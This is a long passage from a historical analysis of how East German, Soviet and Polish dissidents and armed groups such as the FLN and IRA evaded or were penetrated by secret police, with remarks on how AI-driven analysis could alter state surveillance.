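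The best-known test of working in the open was the raid on the Environmental Library in East Berlin. Activists had opened the library in 1986 in the parish house of the Zion Church, with the support of its pastor, Hans Simon. It lent out books that were hard to get elsewhere, held talks and printed a newsletter, the *Umweltblätter*, with the usual note about internal church use. Another group, the Initiative for Peace and Human Rights, published a magazine called *Grenzfall* without the note or church protection. Informers told the Stasi that the activists would print *Grenzfall* on the library's machines on the night of 24 November 1987. If officers caught them printing it, the state could prosecute the magazine's makers and embarrass the church that had sheltered them.

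The officers arrived around midnight and found people printing the *Umweltblätter*. They took the machines and arrested those present, including a fourteen-year-old boy. By the next day supporters were holding a vigil at the church, and groups in other cities joined in. Western television showed the candles and banners. Honecker had made his first official visit to Bonn only two months earlier, and the pictures were awkward for him. By 28 November the authorities had released everyone. The library soon became far better known, and similar ones opened elsewhere.

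The Stasi had known the address, the people and the plan. It was wrong about what would be on the press that night, and it misjudged the public reaction much more badly. But open work was still dangerous after the library's success. In January 1988, when dissidents tried to join the official march in memory of the socialists Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg with their own banners, the police made more than a hundred arrests. Several leading figures soon left for the West, some under threat of long prison sentences. Deporting opponents caused less trouble than jailing them, and West Germany would accept them.

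### Informers among friends

Meeting in churches gave no protection against informers, who could attend like anybody else. Some became leaders. Ibrahim Böhme, who had informed for the Stasi for years, helped found the new Social Democratic Party in October 1989 and was its leading candidate in the free election of March 1990.

*The History of the Stasi* (Gieseke, 2014) describes how Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer and church synod member who defended conscientious objectors and dissidents, informed on his clients. He had been an unofficial collaborator since 1964. After the arrests of January 1988, he represented the singer Stephan Krawczyk. When Schnur told him in prison that Krawczyk's wife, Freya Klier, was also under arrest, Krawczyk broke down and Schnur wept with him. During those weeks, Schnur met his case officer almost every night and passed on his clients' confidences and secret messages.

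Schnur went on to lead the party Democratic Awakening and hoped to become prime minister. In early March 1990 a citizens' committee in his home town of Rostock confronted him with its findings, including 31 thick binders of his reports. He denied everything, went into hospital and confessed days before the election. Böhme remarked at the time that Schnur had "helped many people".

Some people had suspected Schnur, and Bärbel Bohley, a painter and one of the best-known dissidents, openly distrusted him. But prisoners needed a lawyer, and very few in East Germany would take such cases. The dissidents who confided in Schnur followed the advice for low-tech evasion by talking face to face with someone they had known for years and putting little on paper. This kept their words away from microphones and letter-openers, but it gave no protection when the person they confided in was an informer.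 Vera Wollenberger, a peace activist, learned after the files opened that her husband was one of the informers reporting on her.

The Stasi also used informers for *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", its term for covert harassment meant to break up groups without open arrests. Directive 1/76, issued in 1976, set out the procedure. A case usually opened with a hint that someone had broken the law. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, officers then investigated the person and asked about their family, friends and colleagues. They used what they found to write a plan of measures, which could include *Zersetzung*.

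The directive lists methods that had already proved useful. Officers could ruin a person's reputation by mixing true and false claims that were hard to refute. They could arrange for someone to fail at work, or play on rivalries inside a group until its members distrusted each other. To do this, they could use anonymous letters, compromising photographs and hints that somebody was working for the Stasi.

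That last method turned the groups' caution against them. If a group receives an anonymous letter accusing its newest member of informing, it can expel her and may lose an honest colleague, or it can ignore the letter and keep meeting without being able to find out whether the accusation is true. Either way, its members will say less to one another. The real informer, if there is one, can argue for the expulsion to look vigilant. Gieseke notes that people who later read their files learned which friend had betrayed them, and also that some people they had secretly suspected had refused to work for the Stasi.

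*Zersetzung* took a lot of labour. To wreck a career or a marriage, officers had to know its weak points and have people close enough to exploit them. The service could do this to a few hundred opponents at a time, but hardly to the whole population. Konrad Jarausch, another contributor to Spiekermann's volume, thinks the move away from open violence also gave opponents more room. People found that they could decline to cooperate, or give up on promotion and travel to the West, without anything terrible happening. He says that fear of the Stasi faded during the 1980s as a result. That was probably truer of people who had only had minor contact with the service than of those it had targeted for *Zersetzung*.

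### Too little information, or too little sense

Historians disagree about how well the Stasi handled what it collected. Jedlitschka, an archivist at the records office, rejects the idea that it drowned in its own paper. In his view, its system for managing information worked extremely well to the end. He blames the party's elderly leaders, who did not respond to reports in time and gave the service no clear goals. Booß finds that information processing was often overloaded well before the final crisis. As relations with the West improved, millions of people crossed the border or wrote to relatives on the other side, and the Stasi wanted to check them all. He compares this to looking for a needle in a haystack that keeps growing.

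Jedlitschka's account fits the organised opposition better. In a report of 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and named a hard core of about 60. It had 36 full-time employees for each active member. It also had informers in the leadership, so it can't have lacked information about these groups or analysts with time to study them.

Booß's account fits the rest of the population better. Most of the Stasi's effort went on matters other than dissent. Gieseke calculates that from 1961 on, 70 to 80 per cent of its arrests were of people trying to leave the country, and local offices also had to report on factories and shortages. Anonymous tips diverted more effort. Bruce describes an old man in the district of Gransee who told the Stasi in the 1950s that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. Officers spent a year on the case before establishing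 that she had turned down his advances. In the same district, the Stasi investigated a horse-breeding society as a possible front for former Nazis and found nothing.

Some of the Stasi's failures came from a lack of reports rather than a shortage of staff to read them. In the 1960s somebody painted hostile slogans in Dabel, a village in the north, once on the local policeman's house. Officers were sure that the villagers knew who had done it, but for years nobody told them, although the historian Jan Palmowski later identified 46 informers among the inhabitants. Reading reports faster would not have identified the painter, but a camera in the village street might have.

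The Stasi's rewards for officers also lowered the quality of the information it collected. Superiors based promotions and bonuses on the number of informers, meetings and reports. Officers recruited wherever it was easy, so about half of all informers belonged to the ruling party, although only one adult in five did. Neighbours usually knew who the party members were and watched what they said around them. In Perleberg, at least 40 per cent of surveillance operations in the late 1980s started with letters or with tips from people such as headteachers and factory managers, who were not registered informers.

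The Stasi also had to interpret its reports, and Jarausch argues that it fundamentally misunderstood critics such as the scientist Robert Havemann and the singer Wolf Biermann. It took them for agents of foreign subversion when they wanted to make socialism democratic. Officers who believed that the West directed all opposition would look for handlers and money rather than ask why so many loyal citizens agreed with the critics. When the Stasi did report that the public was growing restless, the party's leaders refused to believe it.

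The shortage of analysts, which AI would remove, mattered most when the Stasi was looking for someone it did not know. Faster linking of evidence would have been a serious threat to Schettler and Seewald, the leaflet writers in Karl-Marx-Stadt whom the Stasi took a year to identify. It would have made much less difference to the Environmental Library, whose members the Stasi already knew. They were protected because Honecker needed Western goodwill, which acting against them would have put at risk. A ruler who did not care about foreign opinion could have closed the library in its first week. Statistical studies of Stasi surveillance and the Leipzig protests of 1989 help answer the separate question of whether knowing more about opponents let the Stasi stop them.

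### What the files leave out

All this evidence has a selection problem. The Stasi opened a file only when somebody had come to its attention. A person who passed on banned texts for twenty years without being noticed has no file, or perhaps a single card about something unrelated, such as a trip to Hungary. Suppose 100 people in a region spread leaflets, and the Stasi finds leaflets from 60 of them and identifies 45 of those 60. A historian working from the files would see 45 solved cases out of 60 and conclude that three-quarters of leaflet writers got caught, when the true share was 45 per cent. Nobody knows how many people are missing from the files, so historians cannot calculate a success rate for low-tech evasion from them.

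The surviving files are also a biased sample of those that once existed. Gieseke estimates that Stasi staff destroyed or removed about a quarter of the files in the winter of 1989–90, and the losses fell most heavily on the latest cases and on foreign espionage. Archivists have pieced together some of the torn sheets by hand. Jedlitschka reports that 40 per cent of the documents they had restored by 2012 concerned operations that were still running in 1989. Losses were greater among the electronic records. In February 1990 the East German government ordered the destruction of most of the data carriers, and civil rights activists saved only around 20,000 disks, tapes and other devices. Researchers therefore have to rely largely on the Stasi's written accounts of its computers to judge how well they could link people.

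Officers also had reasons to make their reports look better than the facts. Gieseke warns historians who use the Stasi's files against adopting its view of the world. Political conviction was a respectable reason for recruiting an informer and fear was not, so officers wrote "conviction" on a very large share of the forms. A case officer whose informer had nothing to say might still report that the meeting was productive.

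Memoirs have the opposite gap. The people who wrote them tended to have stayed active, come through it and been well known enough afterwards to find a publisher. Someone who gave up after one visit from the Stasi, or whom *Zersetzung* had left ill and friendless, was much less likely to write a book. Those who did write may credit their own precautions for keeping them safe when the officer responsible was busy with people trying to leave the country. They also had no way of checking until the files opened. In 1989 many of Schnur's clients would have named him as someone they could trust, although he was a Stasi informer.

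## How samizdat and the Polish underground press survived

East German opposition groups could print their newsletters on parish duplicators, but Soviet dissidents rarely had access to a printing machine. They copied texts on typewriters, with carbon paper between the sheets. *Underground News in the USSR* (Brown, 2017) reports that one typing produced six copies. Typists who used very thin paper could make ten or more, though the last ones were hard to read. Readers then retyped the text and passed on the new copies.

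### The copying chain

The best-known samizdat periodical was *A Chronicle of Current Events*, a typed bulletin on political trials and other human rights abuses that dissidents started in Moscow in April 1968. The editors didn't print their names. They asked readers with news to tell whoever had given them their copy, who would then tell the person they had got it from, and so on until the news reached the editors. Brown notes that the editors also warned readers never to trace the chain. Issue 27 (1972) included reports from Ukraine, Lithuania, labour camps and psychiatric hospitals, along with corrections to earlier issues.

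Suppose someone types six copies of an issue, two of them reach people who each type six more, and the same happens with every later batch. The number of typists doubles each round, so after five rounds 31 typists have made 186 copies. If only one copy in each batch reached someone willing to retype it, five rounds would produce 30. The *Chronicle*'s reach therefore depended heavily on how many readers had a typewriter and were brave enough to use it.

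If the police seize one of the 186 copies at random, it has about an even chance of coming from the last round. Its letter shapes may identify the typewriter, but the typewriter's owner has probably never met the editors. To trace the text back to the first typist, the police need the holder of the copy and then four typists in turn to reveal where they got it. If each of the five has an even chance of talking, the police will succeed about once in 32 attempts. If each has an 80% chance, they will succeed about one time in three.

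An early seizure does more damage than a later one. If the police take one of the two copies from the first batch before its reader can retype it, 90 further copies never get made.

Police who seized many copies could also infer which were typed from which, because typists often repeat the mistakes in the copy they work from. Scholars have long used shared mistakes to draw up family trees of medieval manuscripts, and software could do the same quickly for typed pages. The tree would contain no names, but it might help the police decide whom to question first.

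Communist governments also tried to control photocopiers and typewriters. Soviet institutions kept photocopiers in locked rooms, and the KGB collected type samples from office typewriters, but ordinary people could buy a typewriter in a shop. Romania went further in 1983, when it required owners by decree to register their typewriters and give the police a type sample. Such samples help only if the police have one from the right typewriter, which was the Stasi's problem with the Karl-Marx-Stadt leaflets.

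### The *Chronicle* and Case 24

The KGB knew who was behind the *Chronicle* almost from the start. The first issue was dated 30 April 1968. On 11 June, KGB chairman Andropov sent the party's Central Committee a memorandum, *A Chronicle of Current Events* (1968), that named Pavel Litvinov, Natalya Gorbanevskaya and Pyotr Yakir among those preparing and distributing the journal. Gorbanevskaya, a poet and translator, was its first editor. Yet Vera Chalidze, who retyped issues in Moscow and knew Gorbanevskaya personally, told Brown that she hadn't known about the editing.

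The KGB did not arrest Gorbanevskaya until December 1969. She was confined in a psychiatric hospital until 1972, but her colleagues kept the *Chronicle* going. In January 1971 Andropov reported that the KGB had identified roughly 300 people in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and other cities who produced samizdat. His report appears in *Judgement in Moscow*, by the former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Bukovsky believes millions read samizdat, but says nobody, including the KGB, could count them. He estimates that the authorities usually found about half of those responsible for anonymous leaflets, slogans and similar protests.

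In January 1972 the KGB began searches and arrests in Moscow, Kiev, Vilnius and other cities under the name Case 24, essentially an investigation of the *Chronicle*. That year it arrested Yakir, who had spent much of his youth in Stalin's camps, and Viktor Krasin, another contributor. Martin Dewhirst, who prepared the *Chronicle* for broadcast on Radio Liberty, told Brown that investigators threatened the two men with the death penalty and that both broke down.

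The *Chronicle*'s report *Case 24 (part one)* (1972) records that on 4 November Yakir told his daughter, who was visiting him in prison, that he now considered the *Chronicle* harmful. He said that each new issue would lengthen his and Krasin's sentences and lead to new arrests. His investigators confirmed that there would be more arrests, and not necessarily of the people who had made the issue.

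Investigators then confronted other suspects with what Yakir had told them, sometimes with Yakir in the room. Markov, from Obninsk, had denied retyping and circulating the *Chronicle* but admitted it when he faced Yakir. Adele Naidenovich, whom Yakir accused of bringing him texts to send abroad, continued to deny it. One investigator travelled to Siberia to question Krasin's exiled wife, Nadezhda Yemelkina, who apparently told him nothing. Krasin then asked her over the telephone to cooperate, and she revealed where they had hidden papers in the forest.

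In the copying example, the police had to persuade five people in turn to talk. Yakir and Krasin knew so many people that the KGB could skip most of the chain. Even a reader whose only contact was Yakir was at risk.

The *Chronicle* stopped after issue 27, dated 15 October 1972, although the KGB had not arrested everyone who could produce it. When the editors resumed publication, they explained why they had stopped in the statement *To readers of the "Chronicle", December 1972* (1972). The KGB had threatened to answer each new issue with arrests, and people suspected of distributing old issues were also at risk. The editors called this a "tactic of hostages". Anonymity had become a burden to them because the KGB could punish other people for what they published. But the editors decided that staying silent would help the tactic succeed.

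In May 1974 three issues of the *Chronicle* came out at once, with dates that filled the gap in publication. Brown describes how Tatyana Velikanova, Sergei Kovalev and Tatyana Khodorovich gave up their anonymity and handed copies to foreign journalists at a press conference. By 15 May radio listeners in the Soviet Union could hear about the new issues and an open letter from the three, according to the archive entry for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Samizdat Review* (1974). Once the three had publicly taken responsibility for distributing the *Chronicle*, it was harder for the KGB to justify arresting others for it.

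Their decision had serious consequences. A court sentenced Kovalev to seven years in a labour camp, Khodorovich left the country, and the KGB arrested Velikanova in 1979. Others took over each time. Yuri Shikhanovich, the last editor, had already been a target of Case 24. An entry in the *Chronicle*'s *Case 24* collection records that the KGB searched his flat in January and May 1972 and arrested him after a third search that September. He later returned to the *Chronicle*, and the KGB arrested him again in November 1983. The last issue to circulate, number 64, was dated June 1982 but didn't appear until the summer of 1983. Shikhanovich and his colleagues had prepared another but never released it.

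Travellers and probably diplomats carried issues abroad, where Amnesty International published them in English from 1971. Time's *The Press Samizdat West* reports that Litvinov and another exile, Valery Chalidze, edited a related journal in New York. Because copies existed abroad, the KGB could not destroy the text by seizing every copy in a Moscow flat.

Andropov had the editors' names fifteen years before the *Chronicle* stopped publishing, so better identification can't explain the timing. By 1983 many experienced dissidents were in camps or abroad, and editors had become harder to replace. Relations with the West had also collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, so the government had less to lose by making arrests. The record doesn't show which mattered more.

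### Printing in Poland

In 1976 two unconnected groups of young Poles smuggled duplicating machines into the country, as Doucette recounts in *Books Are Weapons* (2017). The machines let publishers print longer texts in much larger numbers without relying on readers to retype them. Poles called the result the "second circulation" rather than samizdat.

Printing required more people, space and money than typing. The government controlled the sale of paper and printing supplies, and officers searched the homes of known opponents, so publishers had to work elsewhere. Readers paid for their copies, which helped cover costs.

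In Dudek's interview *Solidarity and the Underground Press* (2015), Roman Kurkiewicz recalls that printers used a floor-cleaning paste instead of ink, which left thousands of books smelling of freshly cleaned floors. Couriers took microfilms of the weekly *Tygodnik Mazowsze* to printers around the country, who produced 20,000 to 50,000 copies of each issue. Typists making six copies at a time would have had to type each issue more than 3,300 times to produce even 20,000. Publishers printed different pages of a book in different places, so they lost only part of it in a raid. Kurkiewicz thinks it helped that the network was not well coordinated and that people relied on friends and relatives.

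The press grew fastest after August 1980, when the government accepted the independent trade union Solidarity. About 400 new unlicensed journals appeared within a few months, according to the Sejm Library (2019), and independent publishers brought out some 2,000 titles before the government imposed martial law on 13 December 1981. The authorities then interned editors and printers and confiscated equipment. Even so, some forty underground publishing houses were operating by the end of 1982, according to Country Studies' *Politics and the Media*.

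In the summer of 1987, analysts in the secret police (SB) wrote a secret assessment of the underground press, which the historians Olaszek and Wołk published in *Drugi obieg wydawniczy w oczach Służby Bezpieczeństwa* ("The second circulation in the eyes of the Security Service"). The analysts counted about 750 periodicals in the first half of 1984. The number fell to about 350 after an amnesty and a wave of arrests and raids, rose to 490 by June 1986, fell to 130 that November and was back up to 411 by June 1987. The police had recorded 1,759 titles since the start of martial law, so more than three-quarters had stopped or paused. They may have missed some, because a list from the Hoover Institution (1998) has 2,428 Polish titles, although it may cover more years.

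Individual publications were much less durable than the press as a whole. Of the 411 periodicals appearing in June 1987, only 112 had started before 1983, while 147 had started since the beginning of 1986. Many underground book publishers were also short-lived. The SB recorded the names of 406 publishing houses, about 250 of which disappeared after one or two books or when the police broke them up early.

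Publishers also shared their losses. In 1986 they set up a fund that insured books, equipment and people for six months at a time. Another fund, which had received $109,000 by mid-1987, mostly from the West, gave grants and loans to dozens of publishers. A publisher who lost a printing machine in a raid therefore had some chance of replacing it.

### What the Polish secret police could not do, and what they chose not to do

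Historians disagree about whether the SB was unable to destroy this press or preferred to keep it under watch. *The Operational Strategy of the Security Service (SB) towards the Second Circulation* (Kuta, 2022) cites the historian Grzegorz Waligóra, who believes that in the late 1970s the SB followed the principle that "control is better than elimination". It gathered information and harassed publishers but made no decisive attempt to stop them. Inability is the better explanation for the years after December 1981, when the SB and army units did set out to get rid of the underground press. In May 1984 SB officers admitted in a secret report that they had failed to destroy its rebuilt printing base.

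The authorities' restraint became more important later. Amnesties in 1984 and 1986 freed imprisoned activists. Kuta writes that the authorities made limited use of criminal punishment because they feared Western economic sanctions. A new law in October 1986 made it easier to punish publishers with fines and confiscations, and losing a car could hurt a small publisher badly. Poor intelligence also kept publishers out of prison. Officers complained that they didn't know enough about who ran the publishing houses, and that much of what they did know would not stand up in court.

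The figures in the 1987 analysis can be used to check whether the press did worse where the police watched it more closely. The analysts listed how many periodicals in each province were "under control", their term for those on which officers had opened a case.

| Province | Titles since December 1981 | Still appearing in June 1987 | Of those, under SB control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 367 | 88 (24%) | 22 (25%) |
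| Wrocław | 165 | 49 (30%) | 28 (57%) |
| Kraków | 154 | 51 (33%) | 45 (88%) |
| Gdańsk | 131 | 32 (24%) | 26 (81%) |
| Katowice | 106 | 27 (25%) | 14 (52%) |
| Poznań | 76 | 17 (22%) | 15 (88%) |

Kraków had one of the highest rates of control and also the largest share of titles still appearing. Warsaw and Gdańsk had the same survival rate, although the secret police (SB) had cases on 25 per cent of the titles in one and 81 per cent in the other. Six provinces are too few to prove much, and officers may have opened more cases where periodicals lasted longer. Still, there is no sign that opening more cases shut down more titles. Research on Upper Silesia examines whether what the secret police knew kept people from protesting.

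Officers often learned little from an open case. The analysts wrote that officers knew very little about the printing side of the business and made many mistakes in their reports on editors. Distribution was easier to uncover, they found, because distributors had to expose themselves to reach readers. The analysts blamed the poor results mainly on a shortage of informers. Kuta explains that it was hard to place an informer in a team of a few people, and just as hard to use what the informer reported. If only two people knew where a press was, one of them would know after a raid that the other had talked.

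Raids also made officers' knowledge of the opposition out of date. In 1986 and 1987 the SB carried out Operation Brzoza, four waves of searches and warning talks that covered more than 4,700 activists. The interior minister, Czesław Kiszczak, told the party leadership in January 1987 that most of them had given up their activities. By that summer, his ministry's analysts reported that the opposition had regrouped and that officers in many places had to start over. The analysts estimated that about 5,000 people worked in underground publishing, but admitted they had too little information about them.

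Other evidence suggests deeper infiltration. Henryk Karkosza, who ran an underground publishing house in Kraków, was an SB informer. He represented his publishing house in the main fund that supported underground publishers, which let SB officers learn about many of the others. In Konin, an informer published an underground paper with the SB's help for almost four years. An SB officer ran another publishing house under a false name. Infiltrated publishers still printed real texts, but the SB could influence what they published and learn who their partners were.

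The SB also printed fakes. In one, it altered an interview with Kornel Morawiecki, leader of the militant group Fighting Solidarity, so that he advised revealing the underground's structures instead of strengthening them. Such forgeries were hard to spot because readers didn't know the real publishers and couldn't ask them.

Kiszczak made a much larger claim in 2006, that the SB had let about 60 smuggled duplicators with hidden transmitters into Poland and so knew which basement each one was in. An activist who sent aid from the United States also recalled hearing of such a case in 1984. But the analysts of 1987 said officers knew very little about the printing base. The intelligence department that tracked smuggled equipment may have kept its information from them, and its relevant files did not survive. Still, Kiszczak had reason after 1989 to present his failures as clever restraint. The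 analysts wrote in secret for their own ministry, though they may have stressed the gaps to get more resources.

Kuta concludes that the SB had significantly infiltrated the press. Sowiński (2017), in *Wojna na znużenie*, a study of the large publishing house NOW-a, stresses that the police constantly lacked solid intelligence. He also credits the publishers' resilience, help from abroad and limited police harassment. These accounts are compatible if the SB knew many editors and distributors but far fewer printers. It could not have destroyed the whole press by acting on what it knew, and it chose not to close some publishers it controlled.

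### What better analysis would change

Anonymity was the main protection for Polish printers and for Soviet readers who retyped texts, and better analysis would weaken it. The SB's analysts complained that information about the same publishers was scattered among different departments. They wanted a central list of everyone involved, including people only loosely connected to the press, and a single index of underground publications at the police forensic laboratory. AI could now link much of this information automatically. Software that identifies authors by their writing might also help to find editors, though the *Chronicle*'s editors wrote in a deliberately dry style.

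AI would also make wiretaps more useful. Under a 1968 rule that Kuta describes, the SB kept recordings from bugged rooms for ten days and telephone recordings for five. A modern service could keep every recording and search it again later. But Polish publishers rarely discussed their work on the phone, and they used codes in letters.

The large number of titles protected the press, partly because officers had too little time to investigate each one. The SB counted 85 new periodicals between mid-September 1986 and the end of June 1987, or about nine a month. If nine started every month and each lasted four years, about 430 would be appearing at any time, close to the 411 the SB counted. If faster identification cut their average life to one year, there would be about 108. The real press was never this steady, and more arrests would probably discourage people from starting new titles. But in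 this simple case, some of the press would survive because new publishers would keep replacing those who stopped. AI would reduce the protection that came from overworked officers, but it would not reduce people's willingness to start again.

AI analysis would not remove official restraint, which depended on what the government wanted from the West, but it might change how much a ruler valued that restraint. Doucette argues that the underground press built the civil society that forced the Polish government to negotiate in 1988 and 1989. The historian Stephen Kotkin gives more weight to the country's debts and the loss of Soviet support. A ruler who believed Doucette would have good reason to act earlier than the SB did.

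Better analysis could also let a ruler punish more people without filling the prisons. The SB was already moving towards fines and confiscations, which caused less trouble abroad than long prison sentences. To fine thousands of printers and distributors, it had to identify them, and in 1987 it still didn't know who many of them were.

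## What secrecy cost armed movements

In the late 1980s the Polish authorities often punished underground publishers by taking their money or cars. Governments treated armed groups far more harshly, sending soldiers after them and sometimes torturing or killing prisoners. Because a mistake could be fatal, these groups had stronger reasons to be secretive.

Histories and official inquiries cover four such cases well: Algerian nationalists in Algiers in 1957, the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, Osama bin Laden's years in hiding, and the Lebanese group Hezbollah in 2024. Cells, couriers and silence made their messages hard to intercept, but their enemies reached them through people, equipment they had bought and, in bin Laden's case, a silence that looked odd. Secrecy also made the groups slower and smaller, and left their members unsure whom to trust.

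### The trade-off between secrecy and efficiency

Members of a secret group have to communicate to act together, but each contact is someone they could name if arrested. Enders and Su (2007), in *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure*, model this as a trade-off between security and communication. They argue that when a government gets new powers to attack networks, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, rational terrorists reorganise to become harder to penetrate. Reorganising affects which attacks they attempt, how complex the attacks are and how often they succeed, so surveillance can limit a group even if it catches nobody.

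The shape of the network matters too. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2008) represents a group's members as points and draws a line between any two who communicate. Suppose the police are equally likely to arrest any member of a five-person group, and the prisoner names every contact.

| Shape | Pairs in contact | Other members exposed by one arrest | Steps a message takes between two members |
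|---|---|---|---|
| Star: four people each deal only with a central person | 4 | 1.6 on average, 4 at worst | 1.6 on average, 2 at most |
| Chain: each person deals only with the next | 4 | 1.6 on average, 2 at worst | 2 on average, 4 at most |
| Fully connected: everyone deals with everyone | 10 | 4 every time | 1 every time |

In the star, arresting the central person exposes four others and arresting anyone else exposes one, so the average is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.6. The chain has the same average, but its messages take longer.

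*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a score that multiplies secrecy, *S*, by information, *I*. Secrecy is *S* = Σ *α*ᵢ*u*ᵢ, where *α*ᵢ is the chance that member *i* is discovered and *u*ᵢ is the share of the group that stays hidden afterwards. Information is higher when messages take fewer steps, and here it can be 1 divided by the average number of steps. The star scores 0.48 × 0.625 = 0.30 and the chain 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24. The fully connected group scores zero because one arrest exposes everybody.

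Prisoners do not always talk, though, and the police do not notice every meeting. If the police discover each of the prisoner's contacts with probability *p*, the star scores 0.5 − 0.2*p* and the fully connected group 0.8 − 0.8*p*. The fully connected group therefore does better until *p* reaches one half, after which the star does. Lindelauf and colleagues also found, more generally, that one of these two shapes is best, depending on how likely the authorities are to detect a link. Software that connects people's traces raises *p*. In this model it would hurt even a group that adapted perfectly, because most of its members would have to give up direct contact with each other.

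The star's weakness is that its central member deals with everybody and so is easier to notice. If a member's chance of arrest is proportional to the number of contacts, the central person is arrested half the time. An arrest then exposes 2.5 others on average, against 1.75 in the chain, and the chain now scores higher than the star (about 0.23 against about 0.19). When exposure depends on position like this, Lindelauf and colleagues find that networks resembling cells do best. Five people are too few to form several cells, but the same principle applies: no single arrest should expose most of the group.

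These models omit a lot, including differences in members' loyalty and informers, who expose people without being arrested. They are also hard to test, because the evidence has the same gap as the Stasi's files. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that what researchers know about a secret network depends on who observed it and what those observers held back. The theory matched most features of the network behind the 2002 Bali bombing, but investigators had already uncovered that network.

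### Algiers, 1957

The National Liberation Front (FLN) had been fighting for Algeria's independence from France since 1954, and in 1956 it began killing European civilians in Algiers. *Gathering of Human Intelligence in Counter-Insurgency Warfare* (Pierre, 2009), a French officer's thesis, puts the FLN's strength in the city at about 1,200 fighters and 4,500 political activists. Fighters belonged to cells of three, which had no contact with neighbouring cells and communicated with their chief through letter boxes. Ordinary members knew only the head of their own cell, according to Derradji's *Account of The Algerian Urban Guerrilla Network*. The FLN also kept reserve networks to replace any that the French broke. Yacef Saadi, who ran the armed operations, recalled changing hiding places 17 times in one month.

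In January 1957 the civilian authorities gave police powers to General Jacques Massu, commander of a parachute division. With other units, he had close to 12,000 men, or about two for every FLN member by Pierre's estimate. They could search homes at night and detain anyone they considered dangerous. Colonel Roger Trinquier, who ran police operations, divided the city into lettered blocks and numbered groups of houses. He also linked every inhabitant to an address on paper by issuing identity cards, so a patrol that found a man in a house at night could see whether he lived there.

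The soldiers also made mass arrests and tortured many of the people they detained. Cells protect a network best when arrests are rare and a prisoner's contacts have time to get away, and less well when an army can detain hundreds of people at once and question them all. By Pierre's figures, the division arrested 1,827 people and killed 200 between 20 January and 31 March. *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, a French government history from Chemins de mémoire, says that more than 2,000 suspects disappeared during the whole battle, which is hard to reconcile with Pierre's figure of 200 killed.

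How much the torture contributed is still in dispute. Pierre writes that most detainees knew nothing about coming attacks, and that most of those who were tortured gave plenty of false information. The journalist Edward Behr, no defender of torture, thought Massu could not have won without it. Colonel Yves Godard, Massu's deputy, said it had been unnecessary. Pierre relied heavily on memoirs by people with reputations to protect, because the French archives were still closed.

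By early April the French had dismantled the network that planted the bombs, but the FLN recovered in only about two months. On 3 June three more bombs killed three people and wounded 88. Massu then put Godard in charge of the city, and Godard relied more on infiltration. Captain Paul-Alain Léger recruited Algerians, mostly relatives of people the FLN had killed or tortured, and sent them into the Casbah, the crowded old Muslim quarter, to watch for suspicious behaviour.

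After the French had caught most of the FLN's leaders in Algiers, Léger kept pretending that its command there still existed. He asked FLN units in the countryside for reinforcements in the command's name, and the French captured the fighters as they arrived. The FLN's own precautions probably made this easier, because people who took orders from someone they had never met had no simple way to tell that the sender had changed. When the pretence became hard to maintain, the French announced that they had infiltrated the FLN, which made its members suspect one another.

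The French captured Yacef on 24 September and killed his closest lieutenant on 8 October, which ended the battle. The cells had held out for about nine months against an army with almost unlimited powers. Pierre argues that France then lost the war because the army's brutality drove undecided Algerians towards the FLN and weakened French resolve. Algeria became independent in 1962.

### The IRA and its hunt for informers

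The Provisional IRA, which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, at first organised itself like a regular army, with companies, battalions and brigades. By the mid-1970s the security forces knew who most of its members were. In December 1977 Irish police arrested Seamus Twomey, one of its leaders, and searched a flat he had been using, where they found a plan to reorganise the movement. According to the text reproduced by Alpha History, detention orders of three and seven days were "breaking" volunteers under interrogation. The Irish Times' *IRA 'oversight' of Sinn Féin has roots in 1977 document* reports that the plan called for "secrecy and strict discipline" and for specialised cells. The authorities therefore had the plan almost as soon as the IRA had written it.

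The date of the IRA's move to cells is uncertain. British state papers described in The Irish Times' *Security files point to emergence of 'dirty war'* date it to 1978. Magill's *The Bryson Incident and the Provisional IRA* cites a British regiment's account in which the IRA's Belfast commander was already planning 32 cells in 1973. Several rural units kept their old structure.

Cells made the IRA smaller and more cautious. It had more than 1,000 members in Belfast alone in the early 1970s, but only 200 to 350 active volunteers altogether in the 1980s. Brigade staff took charge of many of the weapons, so a unit with a plan had to apply for equipment and wait for approval.

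Separate cells also make leaks hard to investigate. If operations by three different cells fail, no member of any one cell can see the pattern. The IRA gave the job of investigating leaks to its Internal Security Unit. According to the interim report of Operation Kenova (2024), a police inquiry, the unit vetted recruits, reviewed failed operations, and interrogated and killed people it judged to be informers. Its members could therefore learn about cells that knew nothing of each other. In terms of the five-person example, the unit restored the central person that the cell structure was designed to remove.

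The British Army had an agent inside that unit, codenamed Stakeknife. According to a summary from the Police Service of Northern Ireland, the Army recruited him in the late 1970s, and he worked for it for more than a decade, meeting his handlers about once a week. Investigators recovered 3,517 intelligence reports attributed to him, including at least 377 from an 18-month period near the start, or almost five a week. The British government has refused to confirm his identity. The press named Freddie Scappaticci as Stakeknife in 2003, and he denied it publicly until his death in 2023. The final report of Operation Kenova (2025) notes that he told his wife and another woman that he was Stakeknife.

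In its statement on the *Final Report*, Operation Kenova says that "time and again" the security forces did not act on Stakeknife's reports, apparently because they put protecting him ahead of saving lives. The inquiry's prosecution files linked him to 14 murders and 15 abductions. In the late 1980s the Army stopped sharing his reports with the police for a while because it suspected the police had used one to identify a murder suspect, which could have exposed Stakeknife.

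The Polish secret police had the same problem with informers in small printing teams. AI-scale surveillance might ease it, because a service with plenty of camera and phone records could arrest someone on an informer's word and let the group believe the arrest was based on the records.

The fear of informers also did damage. The IRA routinely questioned republicans whom the police had arrested and released, so even a short detention could put someone in danger. Operation Kenova found that some of the people the IRA accused of being agents had never worked for the security forces. The accusations often came from power struggles or quarrels over crime, and occasionally from an affair in which someone wanted a partner out of the way.

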